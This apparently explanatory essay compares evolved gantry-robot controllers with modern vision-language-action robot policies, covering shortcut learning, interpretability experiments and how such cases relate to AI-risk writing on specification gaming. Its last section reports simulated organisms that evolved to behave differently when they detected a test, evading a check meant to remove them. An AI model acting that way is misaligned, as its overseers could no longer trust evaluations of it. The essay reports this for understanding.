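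In Jakobi's minimal simulation for the gantry robot, the swapped shapes and randomised lighting meant that neither the side of the arena nor the brightness of a wall reliably indicated the triangle. The third object in Xing and colleagues' experiment only made the viewpoint less informative. Each bag was still a target from only one viewpoint, but each viewpoint now went with two possible tasks, so the policy needed the instruction to choose between them. This may have been enough because π0 already had some ability to connect words with objects, whereas Jakobi's controllers had to evolve everything they used.

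Variety can also make the problem worse. In a simulated version of the experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. A smaller policy's success on new combinations fell to zero. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) makes the general point that more data reduces shortcuts only if it introduces the relevant variation.

Large collections of robot data often combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. One widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, has 182,158 distinct tasks, but only 165 of them occur in more than one of its component datasets. Xing and colleagues showed that policies trained on it use shortcuts, but could not identify which cues the policies relied on. Jakobi had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since he had to know which features to randomise.

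### Replaying one task inside another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, looked inside five vision-language-action models to find out whether they located objects or replayed memorised movements. They mainly studied π0.5, a policy with about three billion weights. One part processes the images and the instruction, and another, the action expert, generates 50 movements at a time.

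The researchers recorded the activations, the numbers passing through the network, while the simulated robot carried out one task. They then gave the robot a different scene and instruction and overwrote activations in the action expert with the recorded ones at every step. They reasoned that the arm should look for the object in the new scene if the activations represented an aim, such as picking up a cup, and repeat the old movement if they represented a route. In 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes, the arm's movements were closer to the old task than to the new one.

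This result is less surprising than it sounds. The researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action expert, which were the last two if they counted from 0, as they did for another model. Anything the policy computes from the new scene has to pass through the last layers to reach the arm, so overwriting them is close to replaying the old commands. A policy that located objects perfectly would probably have given much the same result.

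As a control, the researchers inserted random activations of the same overall size, and the arm favoured the old task no more often than chance. The content of the recording therefore mattered, but this does not show that the policy normally works by replaying routes. A test on a real arm suggests that it sometimes works differently. Grant and colleagues moved an object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. With the old activations inserted, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, but without them it went to the object.

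Two other models had lower rates, 52.1 and 57.0 percent. In the first, the researchers could overwrite only part of each layer's output, which may explain some of the difference.

Their study of instructions was more informative. A simple classifier could use the activations in a model's late layers to identify what kind of instruction the model had received, with over 99 percent accuracy. Yet when the instruction told π0.5 not to do a task, the arm completed the task in 96.7 percent of 30 episodes. Behaviour alone would have shown that the wording had little effect, but not that information about it still reached the late layers.

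Without the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 100 to 96 percent when the visible objects were enough to identify the task, but from 98 to 12 percent when the same scene was used for ten different goals. Fei and colleagues reported a serious drop only for long tasks, so the two studies conflict on how well this model works without instructions.

### Why nobody has traced a whole policy

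The Sussex researchers could ignore the idle units and trace the rest. This does not work for a large policy. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that each number in a layer mixes parts of many quantities, and that one quantity is spread over many numbers. Almost all of the numbers are also active at almost every step, so there are few idle units to ignore.

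Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of these and matched features to 79 concepts involving motion, objects and space. Depending on the model, switching off a single feature made no difference in 28 to 92 percent of the concept-task pairs they tried. They took this as a sign that several features carried the same information.

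A nearly complete description of a network's activations can also be misleading. One set of autoencoders reproduced more than 95 percent of the variation in π0.5's activations, but when the researchers ran the policy on the reproduced activations, its success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent. These autoencoders had averaged over the 50 planned movements, which erased the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

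*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that a policy can succeed at a task without a general understanding of it, so its features need not correspond to distinct concepts such as "cup" or "grasp". Cliff and Noble made a similar argument about evolved robots in 1997.

Grant and colleagues do not explain which patterns in the image lead π0.5 to choose one movement over another. They also did not test what happens when the entire scene moves together, so they could not tell whether the model's movements are tied to fixed positions in the workspace or to positions relative to the rest of the scene. They predicted that policies would fail when objects moved, but earlier benchmarks had already found such failures. By contrast, Smith and colleagues used the equations of the open-loop gantry controller to predict failures that nobody had observed,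 such as missing an upside-down triangle.

### Which parts of the comparison hold

Robots probably don't use incidental cues just because their networks are too small to do better. The open-loop controller had eight units with 19 evolved numbers each, about 150 in all, and could hardly have contained a general recogniser of shapes. π0.5 has roughly 20 million times as many numbers. In the recent studies, models with billions of weights and extensive training on images and text still relied on viewpoints and familiar scenes when these were enough to predict the right movement.

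The training also differs. Evolution selected the gantry controllers by their results, while most of these policies learned to imitate recorded movements. But neither method specifies which cue to use. A controller scored on the robot's distance from the triangle can use any cue that brings the robot there, and a policy trained on recorded movements can use any cue that predicts them.

RIPT-VLA is a useful intermediate case because it is OpenVLA-OFT with further training that rewarded only completed tasks. In Fei and colleagues' tests, the two models differed by less than 3 points under every change. The further training did not remove the dependence on viewpoint or starting pose, presumably because it took place under the familiar conditions.

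The extreme simplicity of the gantry controllers does not carry over, since it probably owed much to small starting networks and frequent mutations. Gradient training does not similarly favor using only a few pixels, and the overlapping features in today's policies suggest that they often use many signals at once. A modern policy may therefore depend on an incidental cue that is not simple, which makes the cue harder to find.

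Some engineers now deliberately restrict visual input. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) proposes masking the parts of an image that do not matter for the task. The Sussex robots had few inputs from the start, but some still chased reflections. Removing inputs helps only if it removes the misleading cue, and *When Listening Becomes Easier* warns that an input removed permanently may be needed for another task.

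The evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from simulation and from policies fine-tuned on narrow sets of tasks. It does not establish how much newer policies with broader training, such as π0.7, rely on the same cues. Grant and colleagues describe that as an open question.

### The case in writing on AI risk

The gantry robot does not seem to be a standard example in writing on AI risk. It is absent from the best-known collection of surprising evolved solutions, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which contains 32 first-hand accounts chosen from 90 submissions.

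Several of the accounts are closely related, however. Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit that distinguished two tones, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature. When he disconnected parts that seemed to have no role, it worked less well. This is a more severe version of the problem with C2's apparently idle photoreceptor.

In another experiment, simulated animals were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. Some evolved networks used almost no sensory information and still chose correctly, because food and poison always alternated. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order, the remedy Jakobi had used for unwanted cues in the 1990s.

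Lehman and colleagues connect such cases to AI safety through what they call misspecified fitness functions, which reward something other than what the researcher wanted. They argue that these examples show how hard it is to predict the behaviour an incentive will produce. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which introduces a widely used list of similar cases, limits the term "specification gaming" to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

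The shape controllers fit this category poorly. They went to the triangle, as the researchers wanted, and did not exploit an error in the score. Even the controllers that chased reflections evolved under a reasonable fitness function, but their trials had too little variety.

The gantry case is also not evidence of deception or hidden goals. The analysed controllers applied the same rule everywhere, and nothing in them distinguished a test from ordinary operation. When the light or the target changed, they failed visibly. Another account in the collection comes closer to deception. Charles Ofria tested simulated organisms separately and removed any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved not to reproduce when they received the test's inputs, but reproduced quickly outside the test.
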